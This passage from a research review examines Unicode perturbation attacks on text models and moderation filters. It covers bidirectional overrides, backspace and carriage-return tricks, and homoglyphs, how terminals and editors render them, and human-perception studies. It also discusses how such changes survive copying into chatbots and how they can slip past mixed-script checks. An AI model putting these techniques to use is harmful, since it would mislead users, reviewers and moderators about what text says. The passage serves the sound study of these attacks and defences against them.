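Egmont Koblinger, a developer of terminal software, has drafted a specification for text in two directions, which the *Introduction* describes as work in progress. *The basic modes*, another part of the draft, defines a default mode in which the terminal applies the bidirectional algorithm itself. Simple commands that print a file need this because they can't reorder Hebrew or Arabic on their own. But in the first level of the specification, the terminal discards all bidirectional controls before it applies the algorithm, so it displays Hebrew text in the right order but shows the bank-transfer sentence ending in 4321.

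The terminals PuTTY and Konsole already behaved like this. In *Terminal emulators*, Koblinger tested the versions that came with Ubuntu 18.10, a Linux release from 2018, and found that both removed the controls and reordered the remaining text. mlterm did handle the controls, though Koblinger was unsure exactly how and found serious display errors in it. For the Terminal app on macOS, Koblinger had only screenshots, which showed basic support for right-to-left text. npillmayer, in *bidi console*, also found that the Mac's terminal treated Hebrew as right-to-left, but testing Hebrew letters doesn't show how it handles an override.

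GNOME Terminal gained support in version 3.33.3, as Koblinger announced in *Comment 51 for bug 263822*. It reorders text by default, but a program can switch this off. Koblinger's notes accompanying the code (2018) list only the first level of the specification, so that version should also have discarded the override.

An application can implement the bidirectional algorithm correctly and still not reorder text as the attacker intends, because it may change the text before running the algorithm. Khalifa and Tatham, who wrote PuTTY's code for right-to-left text, report in a comment there that Tatham almost completely rewrote the ordering part in 2021 and that it passes the full set of Unicode 14 tests. But an override can work only if the control character reaches that code, and the version of PuTTY that Koblinger tested removed it beforehand.

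Terminals may become easier to deceive as their support for bidirectional text improves. In *Implicit mode, level 2*, Koblinger proposes that terminals store a few bidirectional controls with each character, so that legitimate text that needs them displays properly. A malicious override would then also work. The terminal would drop any controls beyond a fixed number, so a heavily nested attack might fail even if a single override succeeded. The proposal is still a sketch. In 2023, the Unicode Consortium's technical committee approved a separate working group on complex scripts in terminals at Microsoft's request.

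Programs that print changes to source code usually send them to the terminal as plain text, and the Unicode Consortium doesn't expect a terminal to know the grammar of a programming language. It instead recommends that programmers use a tool to clean up the controls in the code itself.

### Backspace, delete and carriage return

Pressing the Backspace key in an editor or web form removes a letter from the text without storing the backspace character, U+0008. There is therefore no reason for an editor to delete anything when it opens a file that contains U+0008.

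Terminals do act on the backspace character, because they imitate machines that printed on paper, where a backspace moved the printing position one place to the left. A terminal moves its cursor left one cell without erasing anything, and the next character overwrites what was there. When a terminal prints c, a, X, backspace, t, the t replaces the X and the screen shows "cat".

A backspace fails to hide the letter before it if no character follows the backspace. If a line ends with c, a, t, X, backspace, the cursor moves back onto the X, but the X stays on the screen and the reader sees "catX". The attacker could add a space after the backspace to cover the X. An attack tool that inserts a letter and a backspace at random positions without adding this space will sometimes leave the letter showing, even in a terminal.

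A carriage return doesn't erase anything either. "Goodbye World" covers "Hello" only because it is longer. If "Hello" came second, it would cover only the first five letters, and the reader would see "Helloye World". Terminals generally ignore the delete character, U+007F, when a program prints it, so it wouldn't hide the letter before it.

Browsers don't remove the X, which fits the visual artifacts Boucher reported. They normally treat a carriage return in ordinary web text as a space, so "Hello" and "Goodbye World" should both appear.

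Text editors should also show all the text. Vim displays a backspace as ^H, which turns the example into "caX^Ht". In its guidance on source code, the Unicode Consortium advises editors to treat every standard line-break character, including the carriage return, as a line break and never to ignore an unexpected one. An editor that does this would show "Hello" on one line and "Goodbye World" on the next. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* describes backspace as a way to remove characters from view, which is true of code printed in a terminal but not of code opened in an ordinary editor, where programmers do most of their reading.

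Deletion controls are even less likely to work as intended in word processors. The standard file formats of Microsoft Word and LibreOffice are based on XML 1.0, which does not permit the backspace character. A program that receives a backspace has to drop or replace it before saving, and neither would remove the X. A carriage return would normally start a new line or paragraph.

### Why copying defeats deletions

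A terminal stores what is in each cell of its grid, not the sequence of characters that put it there. Once the t has overwritten the X, the grid contains only "cat". If the reader copies the word and pastes it into a model, the model receives an ordinary "cat". A browser might copy the X and the backspace, but it would also have displayed the X.

An attacker can't type the sequence into a chatbot's text box either, because pressing Backspace would delete the X. They have to upload a file or write a program that sends the stored characters to the model. This rules out attacks in which an unsuspecting person reads a passage and pastes it into a translator.

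Such attacks remain possible with reordering. Boucher and Anderson report that bidirectional controls survive copying and pasting in most modern browsers, editors and operating systems. If someone copies the bank-transfer sentence from a web page, the control is copied too, so the pasted sentence still displays "account 1234" in a browser while the model receives 4321. A terminal that discards the controls would again break the attack, because the copied text would display 4321 and contain no override.

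The table lists the reported results for each kind of program. "Untested" means these studies report no specific result, even where the rules make a particular result likely.

| Control | Web browser | Code editor | Terminal | Word processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional controls | As intended in Chrome, Firefox and Edge; wrong order in Safari (2021) | As intended in 12 of 25 combinations (2021) | No effect in PuTTY or Konsole; some effect in mlterm (2018 versions) | Untested |
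| Backspace | Visible artifacts in most browsers | Untested | Hides text printed by Python | Untested |
| Delete | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Carriage return | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

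## What do people notice?

A screenshot can establish what a program displays, but not what a reader makes of it. Many perturbations leave a small trace on the screen, such as a slightly heavier letter or a wider gap, and only an experiment with people can show whether the trace matters. Researchers have run several such experiments, but they have asked four different questions:

- Can people tell the altered text from the original when they compare the two? If they can't, the texts are indistinguishable.
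- Do people who see only the altered text remark on the change without a prompt? If they don't, the change is unnoticed.
- Can people still read the text correctly? If they can, it is legible.
- Do people suspect that something is wrong with the text?

People may be able to read an altered text and tell it from the original without noticing the change or becoming suspicious. For example, "paypâl" is easy to read and easy to tell from "paypal" when the two are compared, but somebody skimming an email might overlook the accent, and somebody who saw it might suspect fraud or assume it was a typing mistake. If readers can't tell two texts apart, they can't notice the change by looking or misread the text because of it. They may still be suspicious, since people sometimes suspect text that nobody has altered.

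### Two letters side by side

Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019), in *ShamFinder*, came closest to testing whether people can tell characters apart. To detect web addresses that imitate well-known ones, they needed to know how similar two characters must be to count as lookalikes. They drew characters in GNU Unifont, the reference font of *Bad Characters*, and counted the pixels that differed between each pair. They then asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, to rate two characters shown in one image from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing").

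The main experiment used 180 pairs, 20 for each difference from zero to eight pixels. Ten participants gave 900 usable answers, an average of five per pair. Pairs that differed by four pixels had a mean rating of 3.57 and a median of 4 ("confusing"). At five pixels, the mean fell to 2.57 and the median to 2 ("distinct"). Suzuki and colleagues therefore set their limit at four pixels.

With only 20 pairs at each difference, this drop may partly reflect which letters happened to fall into each group. It is probably not a general threshold of human vision. The rating scale is also ambiguous, because people can call two characters confusing even when they clearly see a difference. For example, most of the lookalikes the project found for the letter o were accented forms of o, and a participant might well see the accent and still think somebody could mix the letters up.

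Suzuki and colleagues discarded all the answers of anyone who rated a pair with identical pixels as distinct. This is a reasonable check for carelessness, but it means the experiment can't show how often people report a difference that isn't there.

In another experiment, 28 participants rated 30 pairs from Unicode's confusables list. The median rating was again 4, but for three pairs the most common rating was "very distinct". One of those pairs contained a supposed lookalike of u, and the other two contained supposed lookalikes of y. Participants therefore agreed with the computed scores that some listed pairs look quite different. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single characters in one font, and that a surrounding word or sentence might change the result.

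### Fake web addresses

Tran, Sawaya and colleagues (2019), in *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, asked 2,067 internet users in Japan whether each of 18 web addresses was safe, and why. Seven addresses were genuine and eleven were fakes imitating a brand. The question was about safety, but the participants' reasons give some indication of what they had noticed.

The fake addresses for Amazon, Google and PayPal looked exactly the same as the real ones. The fake for the travel site Booking had a very slightly different g. The table shows the results for these four and some of the others.

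| Address | Called unsafe | Called unsafe with a suitable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, identical fake | 31.7% | 0% |
| Google, identical fake | 30.7% | 0% |
| PayPal, identical fake | 63.4% | 0% |
| Booking, nearly identical fake | 63.5% | 0.2% |
| goole.co.jp, fake | 68.6% | 8.1% |
| wikipédia.org, fake | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| paypâl.com, fake | 91.7% | 17.1% |
| expedia.co.jp, genuine | 67.6% | not applicable |
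| amazonaws.com, genuine | 86.9% | not applicable |

Most participants called the PayPal fake "unsafe", but nobody could have spotted it by looking, and nobody gave a valid reason for rejecting it. The participants were suspicious of nearly everything, and they rejected several genuine addresses more often than the identical-looking fakes.

The genuine addresses aren't a fair baseline, however. Tran and colleagues chose most of them because they were less familiar than the brand's main address, such as amazonaws.com, which belongs to Amazon's cloud computing service. The list didn't include the real paypal.com, so we can't tell how many people would have called that unsafe too. We also don't know why participants rejected the PayPal fake twice as often as the Amazon one. The letter shapes can't explain the difference, because both fakes were perfect. Perhaps participants trusted PayPal's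 name less because fewer people in Japan used it.

The seven fakes with visible changes are better evidence of what people notice. Between 69% and 92% of participants called them unsafe, but only 8% to 23% gave a suitable reason, such as the missing letter in "goole". The share who noticed the change probably lies between these figures. Some people who wrote only that they had a bad feeling may have seen an odd letter but been unable to name it, and others were presumably guessing. Tran and colleagues excluded both vague and mistaken reasons from their analysis of who recognised these fakes.

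Even the lower figures come from people who were checking short addresses for danger. If fewer than one in ten of them could point to a missing g, a reader who isn't looking for changes could easily miss a visible one in the middle of a long email.

The browser also affects what people see in an address bar. Some browsers refuse to display certain mixtures of alphabets and show the address in Punycode, a code that uses only plain letters, digits and hyphens. In an example from Suzuki and colleagues, "facébook" becomes "xn--facbook-dya", which is hard to mistake for the real name. In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) ran more than 9,000 test cases on five major web browsers and two mobile ones, including versions from 2015 to 2020. All of the browsers had weaknesses in their rules, and Chrome had started to allow some lookalikes that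 it had previously blocked. In a user study, the addresses that got past the rules were "still highly deceptive to users".

These rules cover only addresses, so a browser that shows a fake address in Punycode will still draw the same letters normally in the text of the page.

### Reading text that looks wrong

Experiments on legibility usually involve changes that anyone can see. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, six university employees and students, all with native or near-native English, read altered sentences and typed what they thought the originals were. The researchers had replaced characters with ones of similar shape, ones whose Unicode names refer to the same letter, or the original letter with a mark such as a circumflex above or below it.

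Even when the researchers replaced characters with a probability of 80%, participants recovered at least 93% of all characters on average. They copied 75% of the sentences with simple marks perfectly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered sentences. This doesn't mean the marks helped, because the sentences differed between conditions and people made slips with the unaltered text too, such as typing the wrong kind of quotation mark.

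These results are strong evidence that people can read heavily altered English, at least when they know they have to decipher it, but they provide no evidence that people overlook the changes. Almost any English reader would find a sentence strange if most of its letters had a circumflex.

Participants did worse when characters were replaced with similarly shaped ones, partly because this method could turn one letter into another, such as h into b. It also altered numbers, which were especially hard to recover. A reader can guess an altered letter from the rest of the word, but can rarely guess an altered digit from the rest of an account number. A high average score for whole sentences can therefore hide errors in the part that matters most to an attacker.

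Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, collected far more judgements. They recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them two altered versions of the same word, without the original. Participants chose the version that was easier to read, or answered that both were equally legible or that neither was readable. The dataset, LEGIT, contains about 21,700 pairs made from 7,600 common English words. Over three rounds, the researchers made the two versions more alike to make the choices harder.

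Three people judged each pair in the test set. All three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs, two agreed on 43.6%, and all three gave different answers on 7.3%. Some disagreement was expected because the researchers were looking for close cases. But it suggests that legibility depends on the reader as well as the text, so one person's opinion is weak evidence in a borderline case.

Legibility also depended on more than how much the text was altered. Seth and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used only the number of replaced letters and how distant the replacements were from the originals. Its predictions matched the researchers' judgements 56.7% of the time. Limiting the number of changes, as many attack studies do, therefore doesn't reliably ensure that people can read the result.

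The participants never typed the word they had read, so they could have been confidently wrong. Seth and colleagues give the example of "man" altered to "ban", which looks legible to someone who doesn't know the original. The researchers left out words of fewer than four letters to make such cases rarer. They also note that they tested words in isolation, and that a sentence would often help people work out a damaged word.

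Seth and colleagues accept that most attacks on text are perceptible, but they describe the perturbations in *Bad Characters* as an exception, indistinguishable from the original text. They cite the 2021 paper for this claim and did not test it with their own participants.

### The survey on added accents

Some of the *Bad Characters* researchers later ran a study with readers, but on a different attack. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) tried to defeat the OCR defence from the 2021 paper by adding up to five combining marks, such as accents and dots, to a sentence. These marks change how the text looks, so the researchers deliberately gave up imperceptibility and studied whether people could still understand the text.

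The survey collected responses from 200 Mechanical Turk workers with at least a US high-school education, six of which were discarded as low quality. The remaining 194 people first retyped five sentences, leaving out the marks. The paper reports accuracy of 93.3% to 97.9%, but gives this as the range for three sentences and doesn't explain what happened to the other two. Most mistakes replaced the right word with a similar one, such as "tube" for "tub" or "laid" for "lay". The stored sentences differed from the right answers by only a mark or two, so a few people misread even lightly altered text.

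The participants then decided which of 12 altered sentences were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Between 80.4% and 99.5% gave the expected answer, depending on the sentence, which shows that most people understood the sentences. The lowest score was for "this band sucks anyways", which the researchers counted as toxic. People may have read that sentence correctly but not found it toxic. Nobody rated the same sentences without marks, so the survey can't separate the effect of the marks from ordinary disagreement about what is toxic.

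Boucher and colleagues also write that such marks are often "scarcely more perceptible than invisible perturbations". Their survey doesn't test this, because its first question asked people to remove the marks and gave an example. Everyone therefore knew about the marks before reaching the toxic sentences, even though the advertisement had carefully avoided mentioning accents or unusual marks.

### Suspicion of substituted words

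Researchers have tested readers' suspicion more thoroughly for attacks that replace whole words, for example with synonyms. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 adults short reviews of films and businesses. Each participant read five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and judged whether each was written by a human or altered by a computer. They judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals to be computer-altered.

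People suspected 60% of the altered texts but, judging by the figure for originals, they would have suspected about a fifth of them even without the changes. The study of web addresses had no figure for originals. People could tell altered texts from originals to some degree, but not reliably. With equal numbers of both, a participant with these average rates would classify about 69% of texts correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

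Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants to mark the words they thought the computer had changed. Participants found 45.28% of the changed words in the altered texts they suspected, and 52.38% in a separate task where the researchers told them how many words had changed. They were more suspicious of texts with more altered words, and much less suspicious when the meaning was clear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they scored lowest for clarity, but 25.5% of those they scored highest.

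The 60% figure doesn't apply to Unicode perturbations, because a good homoglyph leaves the wording unchanged, whereas a badly chosen synonym is visible in every font and often sounds wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded attacks on single characters from their study, reasoning that people easily detect them. That is true of many misspellings, but not of a Cyrillic а that has exactly the same pixels as a Latin a.

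The comparison weakens the common assumption that readers won't notice attacks on text. When several hundred people looked at texts altered by these word substitutions, they were suspicious of most of them. Researchers had designed the substitutions to preserve the meaning and seem natural, but usually checked them with few readers or none.

### Noticing without a prompt

None of the experiments above directly tests the unnoticed condition from *Bad Characters*, because the researchers always told participants to look for something. Suzuki and colleagues asked whether characters were distinct, and Dyrmishi and colleagues explained what computer-altered text was. Seth and colleagues warned in their instructions that some alterations would be "hardly noticeable".

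Tran and colleagues came closest to testing what people notice in ordinary reading, because they asked whether an address was safe without mentioning its letters. But most people don't check 18 addresses in a row for danger, and an attentive participant would soon have learned what to look for from a list containing "paypâl" and "coinbasė".

These experiments also left out most of the perturbations in *Bad Characters*. They tested substituted characters, added marks and substituted words, but not zero-width characters, bidirectional controls or backspaces. More recent work on running text has used software instead of human readers. In 2026 Dilworth used homoglyphs to mislead programs that identify a text's author, and Nemecek and colleagues measured differences in ink. Neither approach can show whether a reader would notice the changes.

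People would probably miss many close homoglyphs. Readers in the address study often failed to name changes that were much easier to see, even though they had been asked to be careful. Pairs with identical outlines need no experiment, because there is no visible difference to notice. The uncertainty is greatest for pairs that differ slightly and for texts that contain many of them.

### Did any study change the font?

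The most useful experiment would show readers the same perturbation in several fonts or programs. None of the six studies in the table reports doing this.

| Study | What participants were asked | How they saw the text |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | Are these two characters distinct or confusing? | Images in GNU Unifont |
| Tran and colleagues | Is this address safe, and why? | A web survey |
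| *Text Processing Like Humans Do* | What was the original sentence? | Font not named with the experiment |
| Seth and colleagues | Which version is easier to read? | GNU Unifont |
| Boucher and colleagues | Retype this without marks. Is this toxic? | A web survey |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Did a human write this, or did a computer alter it? | A web questionnaire |

Seth and colleagues kept the font fixed because fonts draw the same character differently, and they wanted people to see exactly the pixels that their software had compared. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means their results are for Unifont, a blocky font that few people use for email.

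Hu and colleagues compared browsers with different rules for displaying an address. If one browser shows a lookalike and another shows Punycode, the reader's task is different in each. This is useful evidence about address bars, but it doesn't show how well people detect the same lookalike letter in two fonts.

We can only infer the effect of the font from the shapes of the letters. A Greek rho in place of a p, for example, should be harder to spot in Verdana than in Georgia. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but its size is unknown, and a reader in a hurry might miss the rho in either font.

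### Size, attention and familiarity

The size of a difference should affect whether people notice it, because the eye can't resolve very small details. A person with normal eyesight can make out details of about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. One pixel covers about 1.5 arcminutes on a desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch seen from 60 centimetres, and about 0.6 arcminutes on a phone with 460 pixels per inch held at 30 centimetres. A one-pixel difference could therefore be just visible on the monitor and too small to see on the phone. This is only a rough guide, because people can detect misalignments in a line that are smaller than one arcminute, and a faint grey pixel is harder to see than a black one. None of the six studies reports testing the same change at different sizes.

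Altered characters should be easier to find when the original text is shown alongside, since the reader doesn't have to remember what the normal letter looks like. Readers of real messages rarely have the original to compare. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants some altered texts with their originals, but they asked about grammar and meaning and used different texts from the first part of the study, so we can't tell from their results how much the comparison helped.

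Some indirect evidence suggests that attention matters. Participants found more of the substituted words when they knew how many to look for, though again in different texts. People who aren't looking for changes at all would presumably find even fewer. The reader's purpose probably matters too, since a proofreader or a programmer checking code looks at individual characters much more than somebody reading the news.

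The evidence on familiarity is mixed. In one analysis by Tran and colleagues, people who knew only Japanese were worse at recognising the visible fakes, and people who often used the brands were better. That analysis included only the 146 participants who gave a clearly right or wrong answer for all seven fakes. When the researchers analysed each fake separately, knowing only Japanese made a difference for two of the seven. Frequent use of the brands was associated with better results for an Amazon fake but worse results for a Coinbase one. Knowledge of computer security helped with all seven.

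Familiarity with a script should matter most when the change breaks one of its rules. For instance, someone who doesn't know Arabic may think a broken join between two letters is normal. A Russian reader may be quicker to recognise a Cyrillic letter in an English word, but only if the font draws it differently from the Latin letter it replaces.

### Readers who listen

All of these tasks were visual. People who are blind or have poor sight often use a screen reader, which turns text into speech or braille. A screen reader normally works from the stored characters, so two texts that look identical may sound different. None of the six studies reports testing this, so it is an inference from how screen readers work.

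If "paypal" has a Cyrillic а in the middle, a speech program might pronounce the word normally, skip the letter, read it out separately or switch to a Russian voice. A zero-width space could split "fool" into two syllables with a pause between them. The listener might notice something odd, or might blame the synthetic voice, which often mispronounces names. Listening letter by letter would reveal more if the program announced each letter's alphabet.

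Braille can separate letters that look the same in print, because Russian braille is based largely on the sounds of the letters. The Cyrillic р looks like an English p but sounds like an r, and it has the same dot pattern as the English r. On a braille display that uses the Russian pattern for that letter, a Cyrillic р in "paypal" would read as an r. A display set up only for English might show a code or an unknown character.

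Reordering would probably not hide the stored text at all from someone using a screen reader. A screen reader that speaks the bank-transfer sentence in stored order would say "4321", while a sighted colleague would see "1234" in the same message.

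## Does an attack need to be imperceptible, and to whom?

The reader experiments measure how well people detect altered text, not whether an attacker needs to hide the alteration. Some researchers treat imperceptibility as part of the definition of an attack. Others consider it an unnecessary restriction, because spammers and abusive posters often use spelling tricks that anyone can see. Each view fits some attacks, because what an attacker has to hide depends on who reads the text and what the attacker wants that person to do.

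### Why researchers impose the constraint

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states the usual position that attacks must be imperceptible, meaning people don't easily notice the change. Testing this with people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually calculate a proxy, such as the number of changed words. "Imperceptible" also has two senses. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates attacks that try to preserve the text's appearance from those that try to preserve its meaning. Readers can see that a word has been replaced with a synonym, even if the meaning stays the same. A perfect homoglyph looks identical to the character it replaces, so the text keeps both its appearance and its meaning.

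The main argument for requiring attacks to be imperceptible is that the correct answer has to stay the same. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, a program that rates reviews should change its rating, so the new rating is not a mistake. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, therefore requires attacks to leave the correct output unchanged. Imperceptibility guarantees this for human readers, because people who can't tell two texts apart will find the same meaning in both. A researcher can then reuse the original's correct answer without asking anyone.

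Looser limits do not guarantee this. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people whether reviews were positive or negative. Participants gave the expected answer for 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of those in which well-known attacks had replaced some words, so the substitutions seem to have changed or obscured the opinion in about one review in six.

Even a perfect visual match preserves the meaning only for readers whose software displays both texts alike. Some terminals, for example, would reveal the stored account number in the bank-transfer sentence.

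A shared limit on how much an attack may change the text also makes attacks comparable. Without one, an attacker could replace the whole text and report a perfect score. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticise this kind of limit at length, but they acknowledge that measurable rules have helped researchers build on one another's work.

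Finally, a visible change can give the attacker away. *Perturbations in the Wild*, by Le, Lee and colleagues, lists stealth as a requirement of a practical attack, because moderators and software may remove text that looks manipulated, especially when someone alters many messages. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that fake news and phishing must still convince a person after getting past the filter. Such a message does little harm if every reader finds it odd.

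### Why critics reject it

Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers should start by asking what limits a real attacker faces. They describe five sets of rules, from strictest to loosest. The table gives examples of how these rules apply to text.

| Rules | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Alter a given text so that nobody can tell it from the original | A contract with invisible characters added |
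| Content-preserving perturbation | Alter a given text in any way that keeps its content | An insult with spaces between its letters |
| Non-suspicious input | Write anything that looks genuine to a person | An ordinary-looking email |
| Content-constrained input | Write anything that delivers a certain message | Any advertisement for a certain pill |
| Unconstrained input | Write anything | Any string that makes the model fail |

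Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker would have to attack with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past copyright-detection software, but the viewers are on the attacker's side because they want to see the fight, and they will put up with a cropped picture. Other researchers had worried that tiny marks on a stop sign could fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues reply that it is much easier to knock the sign over.

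They accept that subtlety can help, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. But an attacker who can't make an imperceptible change may still succeed with a visible one or with a different text. The simplest method is to send many unaltered messages and hope that some get through, since every filter makes mistakes.

Most of these examples involve images, sound or malicious software. For text, Chen, Gao and colleagues argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022) that someone who posts abuse has to get past the filter and convey the abusive meaning, but that it doesn't matter how many changes readers see. In their example, a real poster put a space in the middle of a swear word and added "peace" three times at the end. A published attack based on synonyms replaced "toaster" in the same sentence with "wassailer".

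Chen and colleagues collected visible tricks like these into a simple program and compared it with existing attacks. Human judges rated, out of 2, how well the altered messages kept their harmful meaning. For toxic messages, the visible tricks averaged 1.98, while the other attacks scored between 0.35 and 1.45. The visible tricks also fooled the filter on 72.4% of the messages in one collection of hateful posts, after about 19 attempts per message.

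The tricks rarely worked on two collections of emails, succeeding on only 1.1% of the messages in one and 6.5% in the other. The target was BERT, a language model already several years old in 2022. The experiment supports the claim that attacks can succeed without being imperceptible, but not that visible changes will defeat any filter.

### What each side concedes

Chen and colleagues accept that keeping changes small matters when researchers train a model on altered texts, because they want good examples. They also accept that spam and fake news work better for the attacker when they read naturally. They propose keeping small changes as a goal, but ranking it below getting past the filter and preserving the meaning.

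Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, adds a dissenting note that small changes are a useful subject for basic research, because they can reveal how neural networks work and may help security later. The paper's overall view is less hopeful, because the best defences against small changes to images succeeded by optimising for exactly that test and seemed not to protect against other attacks.

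The critics can also answer the argument about meaning, because an attacker can preserve a message's content without hiding the change. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020), which tests models with misspellings and similar alterations, allows visible changes as long as ordinary people can still decipher the text. But someone has to check that they can, and Chen and colleagues needed human judges for this, whereas a computer can confirm that two images have the same pixels.

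Some of the critics' objections are weaker for Unicode perturbations. Chen and colleagues complain that attacks designed to be imperceptible often need specialist knowledge and hundreds of attempts. Anyone can copy and paste a zero-width space, although finding the position that best misleads a model may still take many tries. An attacker may choose to hide a change even without needing to, because hiding it takes so little effort.

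### Four situations

The dispute is easier to settle when considering a particular attack. The table lists four situations and the minimum the attacker must achieve in each.

| Situation | Observer | Likely program | Who controls the font | The change must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user pastes somebody else's text | The user, who is the victim | A browser, email program or PDF viewer, then a chatbot or translator | The text's author or the user's software, then the maker of the chatbot or translator | Unnoticed |
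| A poster evades a filter | The people the poster wants to reach | A social media app, often on a phone | The platform | Legible |
| A reviewer checks flagged text | A moderator or programmer | A moderation dashboard or code review tool | The maker of the tool, or the reviewer | Unnoticed, and indistinguishable if the reviewer has the original |
| Only a machine reads the text | Nobody | A program that extracts the stored characters | Nobody, since nothing draws the text | None of these |

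### A user pastes somebody else's text

The attacker has a good reason to hide the change in this situation, because the user is not an accomplice and may stop if the text looks strange. Gilmer and colleagues wrote before people routinely pasted text into chatbots, so this situation is not among their examples, but it fits their category of non-suspicious input. The attacker can usually write the whole text, and then the user has no original to compare it with.

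The change therefore only needs to go unnoticed. The changed text would have to be indistinguishable from the original if the user could compare it with another copy, such as a textbook question or the account number on an earlier invoice.

The user may see the text twice, once at its source and again in the chatbot's text box. A homoglyph that matches the original character in the web page's font may look slightly different in the text box. The change also has to survive copying, which rules out most deletions.

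The output can expose the attack too. Someone who knows no French can still see that the translation of the bank-transfer sentence has the wrong account number, 4321. The attacker therefore needs a user who doesn't check the output, or a task in which mistakes are harder to spot.

### A poster evades a filter

A person who posts abuse or spam wants people to read it. Readers may welcome the content, be indifferent to it, or be the targets of the abuse. The attack can work in all these cases if the message is legible.

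In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (USENIX Security, 2026), Yang, Malloy and colleagues placed harmful expressions within harmless text and used visible formatting and layout to help people pick them out. Moderation software, which works mainly on the stored characters, usually missed them. When the attacker could make up to three attempts, people recognised the harmful content more than 86% of the time, while Yang and colleagues report detection rates below 1% across thirteen moderation systems.

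Some of this effect came from the surrounding harmless text, not the formatting. The filters also made many mistakes even on unaltered text, and one caught only 45% of the insults. Still, the formatting made the attack considerably more effective, and the attack outperformed the older ones that the researchers ran for comparison, including one that used homoglyphs.

The reader study had 370 participants. In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one whose harmful content was easier to recognise. Yang and colleagues used these answers to reduce 108 designs to 21. In the second round, 250 people each looked at 21 passages on a phone, reported whether they could see anything harmful, and typed out what they found.

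The researchers checked the typed answers by hand because participants' self-reports were unreliable. Some who claimed to have recognised everything had named only a word or two, while others who claimed partial recognition had reproduced the entire hidden sentence. Ten of the designs reached a recognition rate of at least 80%.

All the participants had been warned that the study involved harmful language, which could have led them to report harm that wasn't there. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran two more surveys with the same warning but only harmless text. Participants wrongly reported harmful content in 2.74% of judgements in one survey and 3.40% in the other, so false alarms can't explain the high recognition rates.

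The warning may still have made people read more carefully, and Yang and colleagues accept that their figures describe alert readers. A warning makes this attack look stronger because the attacker needs people to find the message, whereas it makes an attack that relies on hidden changes look weaker because participants search for them. Somebody scrolling quickly through a feed would probably miss more than the participants did.

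### A reviewer checks flagged text

A perfect homoglyph doesn't help an attacker when a human moderator decides whether a comment is abusive, because the moderator sees the same insult as everyone else and can remove it. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that a number plate that confuses a traffic camera's software may only ensure that a person looks at the photograph.

Hiding the change helps if the moderator would otherwise remove a message for looking manipulated or recognise it as part of a campaign. A visible change may also pass if it looks like normal writing. Le and colleagues collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from real online text, such as "dirrrty" for "dirty", and used them in attacks. They report that human examiners rely partly on their experience of Reddit and YouTube comments to decide whether a spelling looks natural.

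They tested how natural various attacks were by generating altered versions of five common offensive words and checking which versions at least 50 Reddit users had written. This was true of 82.4% of the spellings collected from real text, 3.2% of those made by an attack that adds accents, and none of those made by DeepWordBug, which they describe as using homoglyphs. The test is less informative about the closest homoglyphs because it compares stored characters, while a moderator can't find a character unusual if it looks exactly like the ordinary letter.

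A programmer who reviews code is in a different position from a moderator, because the attacker wants the reviewer to misread the code and approve it. The change must go unnoticed by somebody whose job is to look for problems and who often has the earlier version alongside. Review tools normally compare the stored characters, so they can mark a line as changed even when both versions look identical, and an unexplained mark may prompt a closer look.

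Hiding the change matters more in code review than almost anywhere else, but it is also especially difficult, because reviewers, not the attacker, choose the editor and font, and GitHub already warns about many hidden characters.

### Only a machine reads the text

An attacker doesn't need to hide a change from people if nobody reads the text. A search engine may index a page that nobody has opened, and a company may collect documents for training a model without anyone reading them. In these cases, a backspace character that would appear as a box on the screen works as well as an invisible one, provided it reaches the model. Tools such as garak test chatbots under these conditions.

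Concealment is still useful to this attacker, but not essential. For example, an engineer investigating a fault could later open the stored document, and a subtle change might delay discovery or let the attacker deny having made it.

The font matters again if the model works from a screenshot, because a homoglyph with exactly the same pixels as the original letter has no effect on such a model.

### Hiding from eyes and hiding from software

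An attacker may also have to get past software that checks for unusual characters. A common method, the mixed-script check, uses the script that Unicode assigns to each character to flag words that combine scripts in unusual ways. It would flag "Paypal" with one Cyrillic letter even if that letter looked identical to the Latin one, because the check doesn't depend on the font.

Nemecek and colleagues tested their homoglyph watermarks with such a check. It allowed Latin letters next to Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, which is normal in those languages, but not next to Cyrillic letters. The check flagged no words in the unaltered text, but 94.7% of English words when they substituted a character wherever they could. When they skipped substitutions that would mix scripts within a word, it flagged only 0.5%.

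Readers might still have noticed the remaining changes, despite the lower figure. Skipping words that mix scripts rules out most uses of the Cyrillic letters that look most like Latin ones. It leaves full-width and mathematical versions of Latin letters, which the check accepts but readers can often see. An attacker could still write all of a word such as "scope" in Cyrillic letters, or replace the one-letter word "a", because neither word would then mix scripts.

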